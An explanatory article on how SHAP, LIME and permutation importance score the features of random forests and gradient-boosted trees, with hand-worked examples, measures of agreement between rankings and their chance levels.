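# SHAP, LIME and permutation importance on tree ensembles: what their agreement and disagreement show about the features a model relies on

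## Tree ensembles, reliance on a feature, and how agreement is measured

A tree ensemble is a predictive model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which analysts widely use on tabular data such as patient records or loan applications. These models often predict well, but they don't directly show why a patient received a high risk score or which columns the model relies on most.

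Analysts mostly use three methods to find out which features (input columns) a model relies on. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. LIME makes altered copies of one row, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear model to the results. Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The three methods often rank the same model's features differently. Whether this matters depends on how the model works, what it means for a model to rely on a feature, and how similar two rankings would be by chance.

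### From a table row to a prediction

A decision tree is a set of nested tests. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, explain how to build one, using records of 270 patients with 13 features each to predict whether heart disease is present. The learning algorithm starts with all the patients in one group. It tries every feature and every cut-off, and keeps the split that gives the lowest prediction error in the two resulting subgroups. It then splits each subgroup in the same way until it meets a stopping rule. Each final group, or leaf, holds a single value, either the average outcome of its training patients or their most common class. The prediction for a new patient is the value of the leaf they reach by following the tests. One small tree in the chapter uses only serum cholesterol and ST depression (a reading from an electrocardiogram), and is easy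 to follow because it has just three tests and four leaves.

Single trees are unstable, because a slightly different sample of patients can produce a very different tree. A random forest reduces this instability by growing many trees and averaging their outputs, or taking the majority class. The algorithm grows each tree on its own random sample of the training rows, and at each split it chooses from a random subset of the features, typically a third of them or the square root of their number. With 13 features, either rule gives about four. If every split could use any feature, one strong feature would sit near the top of almost every tree, the trees would make similar errors, and averaging would help much less.

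Gradient boosting starts with a shallow tree that makes rough predictions. The algorithm subtracts these from the true outcomes and fits a second tree to the remainders, then a third to what is still left, and so on. It multiplies each new tree's output by a small factor called the learning rate. Suppose the first tree predicts 0.30 for a patient who did fall ill, an outcome coded as 1. The remainder is 0.70. If the second tree puts this patient in a leaf with the value 0.60 and the learning rate is 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.36. The finished model adds up hundreds of such corrections. For yes/no outcomes, the software usually adds them in log-odds and converts the total to a probability.

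In an ensemble of 500 trees, each six tests deep, one prediction involves up to 3,000 tests and 500 leaf values, and the same feature appears many times, with different cut-offs and after different earlier tests. In *Random Forests* (2001), which introduced both the method and the first version of permutation importance, Breiman called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go".

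Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, turned that intuition into theorems about computing time. For a single tree, an algorithm can find the Shapley values (the scores behind SHAP) in time that grows modestly with the tree's size. For an ensemble that outputs a voted class, the task is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. The task remains hard even if the trees are tiny, but using only a few trees makes it easier, at least for several kinds of explanation. These proofs concern voted classes. Fast SHAP software for tree ensembles relies on the output being a sum or average of leaf values, which lets it compute the scores tree by tree and add them up.

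### Four questions about a feature

"Does blood pressure matter?" can mean at least four things when the subject is a model that predicts heart attacks:

- Does the model's output change when the blood pressure value changes?
- Does the model become less accurate when someone scrambles the blood pressure column?
- Does blood pressure carry information about who will have a heart attack?
- Does blood pressure cause heart attacks?

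Reliance is a property of a fitted model, so only the questions about output and accuracy concern it. The questions about information and causation are about the process that produced the data, and a researcher could study them without any model.

A model's output can depend on a feature even when its accuracy does not. For example, a model might make a sensible prediction and then add a small amount for the last digit of the patient's record number. Its output depends on the digit, but shuffling the digits among new patients leaves the average squared error the same, because the original digits had no more to do with the outcome than the shuffled ones. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) defined reliance in accuracy, which they called "model reliance", as the model's expected loss (its average error) with the feature scrambled, divided by its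 expected loss with the feature intact. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means that it makes no difference. Values below 1 occur when the model has learned a relationship the wrong way round, so that scrambling the feature improves the predictions.

A model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two identical features, x₁ and x₂, a model that predicts x₁ − x₂, and a random outcome unrelated to either feature. On the original data, the model always predicts zero, and its expected squared error is 1. After x₁ is shuffled, the two features no longer cancel and the error rises to 3, so permutation importance gives x₁ a score of 2. The paper also gives the reverse case, in which a feature affects how widely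 the outcome varies but not its average. The best possible model under squared error ignores that feature, so its permutation importance is zero.

Whether a feature is informative also depends on which other features are already known. A doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is related to a disease at all, or whether measuring it adds anything once the other test results are in. Ewald and colleagues show that neither answer implies the other. If an outcome is "yes" exactly when one of two coin tosses is heads and the other tails, neither toss alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. A noisy copy of a feature that determines the outcome is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is known.

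A feature's importance score for one model doesn't show how much other models rely on it. Fisher and colleagues point out that two models can predict almost equally well yet rely on quite different features. *Permutation feature importance*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, warns that a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for such analyses, therefore distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the learning algorithm. Measuring importance to the algorithm usually means retraining the model on fresh samples of the data.

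Feature scores are even further from measuring causal effects. A model may raise its risk estimate for patients who take a certain heart drug only because doctors prescribe it to people already in danger. Stopping the drug would lower these patients' predicted risk but could kill them. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, discusses this mistake and how tempting it is to read the scores as a guide to what decision makers should change.

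In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from scores that described only the model. These papers typically claimed that a feature had a positive effect on the outcome, or that one feature mattered more to the outcome than another.

### One patient or the whole table

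SHAP and LIME give local explanations, which score the features for a single prediction. Permutation importance gives a global ranking of features over a whole data set. The two can differ without contradicting each other. A rare blood disorder may account for most of one patient's predicted risk and still rank near the bottom globally, because hardly anyone has it.

To compare SHAP with permutation importance, analysts usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many rows to get a global ranking. As Burk and colleagues note, these averages summarise changes in the model's predictions, whereas permutation importance measures changes in its loss. Unlike SHAP and LIME, permutation importance requires true outcomes.

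### A model with three inputs

A model small enough to write down makes these distinctions easier to check. It has three yes/no inputs, A, B and C, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. They are independent of one another, and each is "yes" for half the patients. The predicted risk is

risk = 0.10 + 0.24A + 0.40BC

and the model consists of two trees whose leaf values add up. One tree splits on A. The other splits on B and then, only where B is yes, on C.

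| Tree | Answers | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| A tree | A no | 0.10 |
| A tree | A yes | 0.34 |
| B–C tree | B no | 0.00 |
| B–C tree | B yes, C no | 0.00 |
| B–C tree | B yes, C yes | 0.40 |

A patient with three yes answers lands in the leaves worth 0.34 and 0.40, which add up to a risk of 0.74. The eight possible combinations of answers are equally common. Three of them give a risk of 0.10, three give 0.34, one gives 0.50 and one gives 0.74, so the average prediction is 0.32.

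B and C interact, so the effect of each on the risk depends on the value of the other. Changing A moves the risk by 0.24 for every patient. Changing B moves it by 0.40 for the half of patients whose C is yes and does nothing for the rest, an average of 0.20. Changing C has the same effect, depending on B, even though the tree tests B first and never reaches C for patients whose B is no. It is therefore correct to rank A first by average change, and also correct to rank B and C first by largest change.

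### Measuring agreement between two explanations

The raw scores of different methods are on different scales, so comparisons rest on order and sign. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, drew on interviews with data scientists to define several measures. Three of them look only at the k features with the largest scores, ignoring plus and minus signs when picking them:

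- Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k places filled by features that both explanations include.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if both explanations have it pushing the prediction in the same direction.

Spearman correlation compares the two complete rankings of the features. With n features and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

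Here are two invented explanations of one patient's risk:

| Feature | First score | First rank | Second score | Second rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.12 | 1 | +0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Glucose | +0.09 | 2 | +0.08 | 4 | 4 |
| Blood pressure | −0.06 | 3 | +0.21 | 2 | 1 |
| Body mass index | +0.04 | 4 | +0.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | −0.02 | 5 | −0.03 | 6 | 1 |
| Cholesterol | +0.01 | 6 | +0.05 | 5 | 1 |

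With k = 4, the two lists contain the same features, so the overlap is 1. Rank agreement is 1/4 because only age keeps its position, and sign agreement is 3/4 because blood pressure changes sign. With k = 3, the overlap drops to 2/3, and rank and sign agreement are both 1/3. The squared rank differences sum to 8, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. Agreement for this one pair of explanations ranges from 0.25 to 1 depending on the measure and k, so an "agreement" figure means little in a paper that doesn't name both.

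Sign agreement makes sense only between SHAP and LIME. A negative permutation importance means that shuffling the feature made the model more accurate. It doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers anyone's predicted risk.

### How much agreement chance produces

With only six features, a Spearman correlation as high as 0.77 could still be due to chance. The usual test calculates how large a correlation must be to be rare between unrelated rankings. SciPy's documentation page *Spearman correlation coefficient* gives the standard conversion, t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of features. For unrelated rankings, t approximately follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

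The correlation between two rankings of 12 features must be about 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the two-sided 5% level. With 10 degrees of freedom, t must exceed 2.228 in absolute value. Solving for ρ gives 2.228/√(2.228² + 10) = 0.576, which matches Palomar College's *Critical values for Pearson’s Correlation table (r table)*. The approximation is rough for so few features, and the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* gives a slightly higher threshold of 0.587.

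The n in this test is the number of features, so computing each ranking from ten thousand patients instead of a hundred makes the rankings steadier but does not change the threshold. The threshold rises as the number of features falls, from 0.786 for seven to 0.886 for six and 1 for five. With four features no correlation is high enough, since two random orderings match exactly one time in 24 on average. A correlation below the threshold does not show that two methods disagree, because with so few features the test cannot distinguish agreement from chance.

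Top-k overlap is easier to misread because its chance level is not zero. If both orderings are random, the expected overlap is k/n and the expected rank agreement is 1/n. If the signs are also random, the expected sign agreement is k/(2n).

| Measure | Chance average, top 5 of 7 | Chance average, top 5 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Sign agreement | 0.36 | 0.125 |
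| Spearman correlation (all features) | 0 | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features for COMPAS, a data set about the risk that criminal defendants reoffend. Each list leaves out only two features, so any two lists share at least three, and the overlap is at least 0.6 even when the methods disagree as much as possible. Two random lists share four or five features 52% of the time. With 20 features, as in the German Credit data from the same study, random top-five lists share that many about 0.5% of the time.

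## What SHAP computes for a tree ensemble

The formula behind SHAP dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn something together should share it. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

### The Shapley formula

Any set of features, S, is a coalition. The formula needs a number v(S) for each coalition, which is the output to expect from the model when only the features in S have known values. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the prediction itself. If S is empty, it is the average prediction. Adding feature i to a coalition changes v by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the feature's marginal contribution to that coalition. The SHAP value of feature i is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions that leave it out:

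φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features and |S| is the number in the coalition.

Suppose we reveal the patient's values one at a time, in random order, and credit each feature with the change in v when its value appears. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. For example, three features A, B and C have six possible orders. B comes first in two of them, after both A and C in two, after only A in one and after only C in one. For B, the weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty set, 1/3 for {A, C}, 1/6 for {A} and 1/6 for {C}. In every order, the changes add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. Each SHAP value is a feature's average change over all orders, so the patient's SHAP values add up to the same difference.

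An older heuristic, the Saabas method, follows a patient's path through the tree and credits each tested feature with the change in average output at its split, so the scores depend on the order of the tests. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small models of fever and cough to show that a feature's Saabas score can fall when the model relies on it more. The first model tests fever first and outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both symptoms, Saabas credits fever with 20 and cough with 40, while the Shapley formula gives each 30. The second model tests cough first and adds 10 to the first model's output whenever cough is present. For the same patient, cough's Saabas score falls to 25, while its Shapley score rises to 35.

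Shapley proved that only this formula meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes v gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each. The proof takes v as given, so it does not settle how to compute a model's output when some of its inputs are missing.

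### What it means for a feature to be absent

A decision tree with a test on blood pressure needs a blood pressure value, so a feature can't simply be left out. Interventional SHAP fills the hole from background data:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

It keeps the patient's own values for the features in S, copies the remaining values from a background row, runs the model f on the mixture and averages over many rows. Conditional SHAP instead takes the average prediction among people who share the patient's known values:

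v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent.

### The three-input model by hand

In the example model, risk = 0.10 + 0.24A + 0.40BC, the inputs are independent, so both definitions give the same SHAP values. Each unknown input is "yes" half the time. If only B is known, and it is yes, the expected risk is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.42. The table gives v for every coalition for two patients, one with three yes answers and one whose C is no.

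| Known features | A, B, C all yes | A and B yes, C no |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| A and B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A and C | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.34 |

For the patient with three yes answers, adding A raises v by 0.12 whichever other features are known, so A's SHAP value is 0.12. Adding B raises v by 0.10 if C is unknown and by 0.20 if C is known. B's SHAP value is therefore 0.10/3 + 0.10/6 + 0.20/6 + 0.20/3 = 0.15, and C's is also 0.15 by symmetry. The three values sum to 0.42, which is 0.74 − 0.32.

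For the patient whose C is no, A again gets 0.12. B adds 0.10 when C is unknown and nothing when C is known, which averages to 0.05. C lowers v by 0.10 when B is unknown and by 0.20 when B is known, which averages to −0.15. The three values sum to 0.02, which equals 0.34 − 0.32.

A feature can have a nonzero SHAP value even if changing it would not change the patient's prediction. B's value here is 0.05, but changing this patient's B from yes to no would leave the risk at 0.34, because C is no. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) decompose a SHAP value into the feature's main effect plus half of each two-way interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. B's main effect is +0.10 and its interaction with C is −0.10, so its SHAP value is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

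### Choosing between the two definitions

Suppose we add a fourth column, D, to the table. D is always a copy of A, and the model never uses it. For a patient whose A is yes, interventional SHAP still assigns 0.12 to A and 0 to D. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.06 to each, because learning D raises the expected risk as much as learning A does.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". One argument for conditional values, reported in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (Zhou, Chen and Hu, 2022), is that interventional values can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. A lender's model, for example, may depend on such an attribute through a proxy. Interventional values are better for testing whether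 the fitted model's output changes when a feature's value changes, because only they guarantee a score of zero for a feature the model never uses. However, computing them requires running the model on combinations of values that may never occur together when features are correlated.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes the interventional version as now dominant.

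### How TreeSHAP makes the sum tractable

The example needed eight values of v, and each additional feature doubles that number. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) uses a mortality data set with 79 features, which gives about 6 × 10²³ coalitions.

TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for trees, computes SHAP values without listing every coalition of features. It handles one tree at a time. Within a tree, only the features tested on the way to a leaf affect that leaf's part of the calculation (*QuadraSHAP*, 2026), so a leaf six tests deep involves at most six features, however many features the table has. The algorithm passes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all coalitions that would reach each leaf. It keeps a separate tally for each coalition size because the Shapley weights depend on size.

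For an ensemble of T trees with M features, where each tree has at most L leaves and depth D, Tree SHAP reduces the computation from the order of T·L·2ᴹ to T·L·D². For trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the factor multiplying T·L falls from about 10³⁰ to 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

The two versions of TreeSHAP treat absent features differently. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights the results by the share of training rows that went each way, which the tree has stored. Interventional TreeSHAP fills in absent features from background rows, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of those rows.

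An analyst can choose a version without realizing it. According to SHAP's documentation, since version 0.47 the Python package uses the interventional version if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Liu and colleagues note that the explainers built into XGBoost and LightGBM are path-dependent, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes that version as the most widely used. If a paper reports only "TreeSHAP values", readers can't tell which version produced them.

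### Two trees that compute the same function

Path-dependent TreeSHAP was designed to estimate the conditional expectation from its stored counts, but Zhou and colleagues explain why it often fails to. When a test uses an absent feature, the probability that a row takes the left branch should depend on everything known about the patient, but the share computed from the stored counts reflects only the tests higher up on the same path.

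Filom and colleagues turned this flaw into a proof that the scores can depend on how a tree is built, even when its predictions do not. Their model has two features, and its output depends only on whether each is above or below zero:

| | x₂ below 0 | x₂ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0 | output 2.03 (33% of rows) | output 1 (27% of rows) |
| x₁ above 0 | output 2.03 (1% of rows) | output 2 (39% of rows) |

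One tree tests x₂ first, and tests x₁ only where x₂ is above zero. Another tests x₁ first and then x₂ on both sides. Their outputs are identical for every input. For the 27% of rows with an output of 1, against an average of 1.740, the parameters give these SHAP values:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests x₂ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests x₁ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
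| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional on the sign of each feature, either tree | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The feature with the larger effect is x₁ in one tree and x₂ in the other because the trees compute v differently, for example when only x₂ is known. The tree that tests x₂ first has already separated the rows with x₂ above zero, so its counts give the conditional answer, (0.27 × 1 + 0.39 × 2)/0.66 = 1.59. The tree that tests x₁ first splits all the rows on x₁, the unknown feature, so its counts give the interventional answer, 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.40. Path-dependent TreeSHAP thus mixes the two definitions, and the order of the tests determines which definition applies to each feature. The tree that tests x₁ first produces a ranking that matches neither definition.

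A training algorithm could plausibly produce either tree. The variance left after the first split is 0.160 if the tree starts with x₂ and 0.158 if it starts with x₁, so a slightly different sample could change which feature comes first. Liu and colleagues proved that the path-dependent values can fail to converge to the interventional ones even as the number of rows grows without limit. Neither proof establishes how often rankings flip in an ensemble of hundreds of trees, where different trees test the features in different orders and some of the distortion may cancel. The problem disappears when the features are independent, which is why both versions of TreeSHAP give the hand-computed values for the three-input model.

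### Log-odds or probability

By default, SHAP explains an XGBoost classifier in log-odds and a scikit-learn random forest in probabilities. The change of scale can reorder the features. For the patient whose A and B are yes and whose C is no, the two scales give:

| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.12 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Log-odds | +0.73 | +0.23 | −0.68 |

C has the largest effect on the probability scale and A on the log-odds scale, although the patient, the model and the background are the same. The log-odds scale stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or near 1. Raising the risk from 0.34 to 0.74 adds 0.40 in probability and 1.71 in log-odds. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.34 adds only 0.24 in probability but still adds 1.53 in log-odds. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows the same kind of reordering in global plots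 of TreeSHAP values.

Converting SHAP values from log-odds to probabilities does not give the values SHAP would compute for the probabilities directly, because converting an average gives a different result from averaging the converted values. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average, 2, corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.74. An analyst who wants SHAP values for an XGBoost model's probabilities has to request them and supply background data, since the SHAP package offers that output only with the interventional version.

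### The choice of background data

Every interventional SHAP value is a comparison with the background rows, a point that the *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) illustrates with a model that merely adds up its inputs. In the three-input model, the patient with three yes answers gets a different explanation from each of these backgrounds:

| Background | Average output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
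| All eight combinations equally | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Only patients with three no answers | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only patients with A and B yes, C no | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

All three are correct. They explain why the risk is higher than average, higher than that of someone with no risk factors, and higher than that of a patient who differs only in C. The choice of comparison matters in lending, where US law requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* computes these reasons by comparison with the values of an applicant who passed, and they may differ from the reasons found by comparison with the average applicant.

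The number of background rows also affects SHAP values. A's SHAP value for a patient with a yes answer is 0.24 times the share of background rows where A is no. With 100 random rows, that share has a standard error of 0.05, so the value of 0.12 typically moves by about 0.012 from one background sample to the next. With 1,000 rows, it moves by about 0.004. The package's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows, but Liu and colleagues, citing a report on its issue tracker, say its interventional estimates use at most 100. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that larger backgrounds gave steadier values and rankings, though it tested only one neural network on one data set.

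### What averaging absolute values hides

In the three-input model, B and C have these SHAP values whatever A is:

| B | C | SHAP value of B | SHAP value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Yes | No | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| No | Yes | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| No | No | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The global ranking orders features by mean absolute SHAP value. For B this is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05)/4 = 0.10, and C's is the same. A's SHAP value is always +0.12 or −0.12, so its mean absolute value is 0.12 and it ranks first. Yet B or C has a larger absolute SHAP value than A for three patients in four, all except those whose B and C are both no.

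Averaging also combines the size of an effect with the number of people it affects, as Lundberg and colleagues warned in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Suppose a rare condition adds 0.50 to the risk of 1% of patients, and a common one adds 0.02 to the risk of half of them. Patients with the rare condition get a SHAP value of 0.495 for it and everyone else gets −0.005, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.0099. The common condition ranks just above it, at 0.0100. Averaging the squares instead, which Whitehouse and colleagues list as the other usual summary, gives the rare condition a score about 25 times higher than the common one. A plot with one dot per patient, which Lundberg and colleagues recommend, shows the two patterns separately and preserves the sign, which absolute values remove.

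### How certain the values are

Some software estimates SHAP values from a random sample of coalitions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that rerunning such an estimator on the same model and row can change even the top-ranked feature. TreeSHAP gives the same values on every run once the model and background are fixed. The model itself is still uncertain, because another sample of patients would have produced different leaf values and splits.

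Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, measure how far each SHAP value could move if a few extra patients with unknown outcomes landed in the leaves. They keep the tree's tests fixed, so only the leaf values change. If 20 of the 60 patients in a leaf are ill, its value is 0.333. One extra patient could make it anything from 20/61 (0.328) to 21/61 (0.344). A SHAP value is a weighted sum of leaf values, so a simple search can find the placement of extra patients that moves it most in each direction.

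Zhu and colleagues trained a tree on diabetes data and applied the method, allowing two extra patients. For a 21-year-old predicted not to have diabetes, the SHAP values for glucose and body mass index had sizes of 0.137 and 0.130. Their intervals, 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135, overlap, so this test can't determine which feature ranks first. Both intervals are well above the one for age, 0.053 to 0.073, so glucose and body mass index remain the top two. For a 51-year-old predicted to have diabetes, the interval for glucose was 0.334 to 0.365, far above that of any other feature.

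To check the intervals against retraining, the researchers refitted each model on 100 resampled training sets and recorded how far each SHAP value ranged. Across four data sets, the Spearman correlation between interval width and this range was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests, but 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees, whose tests are more likely to change. The correlation shows that the method identifies which features' SHAP values vary most with retraining, but not that the intervals are wide enough. Some correlation is also expected, because the SHAP values of features that a forest barely uses vary little under either procedure.

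*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) suggests that the top of a SHAP ranking changes less than the rest when a model is retrained. It compared global rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of random seeds. Spearman correlations averaged only 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles, largely because the many features with scores near zero kept changing places. For the top-five lists, the average Jaccard score (shared features divided by all features in either list) was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests. Two lists that share four of five features score 0.67, so most pairs shared at least four.

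Whitehouse and colleagues give confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP, where SHAP is defined on the true average outcome given the features rather than on a fitted model's approximation of it. The intervals therefore help identify which features carry information about the outcome, but they don't measure how much a particular forest relies on those features.

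## What LIME and permutation importance compute

LIME and permutation importance only need to run the model, so they work on any kind of model, while TreeSHAP works only on trees. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016.

### How LIME explains one patient

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the LIME software handles tabular data by default. In a hypothetical example, a patient is 62 and the quartiles of age in the training data are 45, 58 and 67.

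1. LIME cuts each numeric feature at its quartiles, which gives four bins with a quarter of the training patients in each. The patient's age falls in the third bin, 58 to 67. Yes/no features need no bins.
2. It makes 5,000 altered copies of the patient. For each numeric feature of each copy, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from a bell curve truncated at the edges of that bin. For a categorical feature, it draws a category at its training frequency. It draws every column separately, whatever the correlations between them.
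3. It runs the model on every copy.
4. It turns each copy into a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 wherever the copy is in the same bin or category as the patient. A copy aged 59 gets a 1 for age, and a copy aged 68 gets a 0.
5. It gives each copy the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of zeros and ν is a setting called the kernel width.
6. It fits a linear model that predicts the ensemble's outputs from the ones and zeros, with the copies weighted as in step 5. The coefficients are the explanation.

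In symbols, the last step chooses the coefficients β that minimize

Σ πᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ )²

where πᵢ is the weight of copy i, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for it and zᵢⱼ is its one or zero for feature j. By default, according to LIME's documentation, the software uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. With 5,000 copies and an ordinary kernel width, the penalty makes almost no difference.

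The coefficient for age therefore compares copies in the patient's age bin with copies in the other three bins. It doesn't measure how the prediction would change if the patient were a year older. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that any two patients who share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If a tree splits on age at 65, patients aged 60 and 66 can have very different predictions and still get the same coefficients, while a patient aged 68, just across the bin edge, can get quite different coefficients.

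LIME's default kernel width is 0.75√d, where d is the number of features, according to the copy of the code in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*. (Garreau and von Luxburg write it as √(0.75d), which is about 15% wider.) With a width of 0.75√d, a copy that differs from the patient in every feature has weight exp(−1/1.125) = 0.41 for any d. The least similar copies therefore count 41% as much as exact matches, so the default explanation is much less local than the method's name suggests.

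### The three-input model with LIME

In the model risk = 0.10 + 0.24A + 0.40BC, each input is "yes" for half the patients. With three features, the kernel width is 0.75√3 = 1.30, and each mismatch multiplies a copy's weight by w = exp(−1/3.375) = 0.744. After weighting, a copy matches the patient on any given feature with probability q = 1/(1 + w) = 0.574. The features remain independent, so with a very large sample and no penalty, each coefficient is the weighted average output when the feature matches minus the weighted average when it doesn't.

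For the patient with three yes answers, A's coefficient is 0.24 because A always adds that amount. B adds 0.40 only when C is yes, which is true for a weighted share of 0.574 of the copies, so B's coefficient is 0.40 × 0.574 = 0.229. C's coefficient is the same.

For the patient whose C is no, a copy matches on C if its C is also no. Copies with a yes for C now make up only 0.426 of the total weight, so B's coefficient is 0.40 × 0.426 = 0.171. C's coefficient, which compares no with yes, is −0.229.

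| Patient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all yes | 0.24 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| A and B yes, C no | 0.24 | 0.171 | −0.229 |

Like SHAP, LIME gives B a positive score for the second patient, although changing B would not change this patient's risk. LIME's coefficient reflects B's effect across the weighted copies, many of which have a yes for C.

Unlike SHAP values, LIME's coefficients don't have to sum to a fixed total. For the patient with three yes answers, LIME's linear model predicts 0.667, while the model being explained outputs 0.74. For someone with three no answers, the linear model predicts a risk of −0.03. It can't reproduce the interaction between B and C, so it spreads the error over the copies. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found such a gap in all 160 explanations they tested. The average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across 16 data sets, on an output scale from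 −1 to 1. They explained neural networks and allowed LIME only five features per explanation, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to tree ensembles.

### LIME on functions built from rectangles

A leaf of a decision tree covers a rectangle of feature values, such as "age above 58 and blood pressure below 140". The tree's output is constant inside each rectangle. An ensemble's output is constant inside each of the smaller rectangles formed where its trees' rectangles overlap. This let Garreau and von Luxburg calculate the exact values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows.

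Cut the rectangles further until each one lies inside a single bin for every feature. Let v be the output in one of them, s the share of copies landing in its combination of bins that also land in the rectangle itself, and m the number of features on which the patient is in a different bin from the rectangle. With p bins per feature, w again the weight for one mismatch, and K = (1 + (p − 1)w)ᵈ⁻¹, the rectangle contributes the following to the coefficient of feature j:

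- v × s × wᵐ / K, if the patient is in the rectangle's bin for feature j;
- −v × s × wᵐ⁻¹ / ((p − 1)K), if the patient is in another bin.

The coefficient is the sum of these contributions over all rectangles. It equals the weighted average output in the patient's bin for feature j minus the weighted average output in the other bins, as in the three-input model. If the model never uses a feature, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero.

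A rectangle counts towards a feature's coefficient whenever the patient lines up with it on that feature, even if the patient is far away on everything else. Garreau and von Luxburg regard this as a defect. Consider a tree with two features that outputs 1 if age and blood pressure are both in their top quarters, and 0 otherwise. A patient with a top-quarter age and a bottom-quarter blood pressure would get 0 at any age. With default settings, LIME still gives age a coefficient of 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a patient inside the rectangle. The researchers expect such artifacts to be less visible with many features, because fewer rectangles then line up with the patient.

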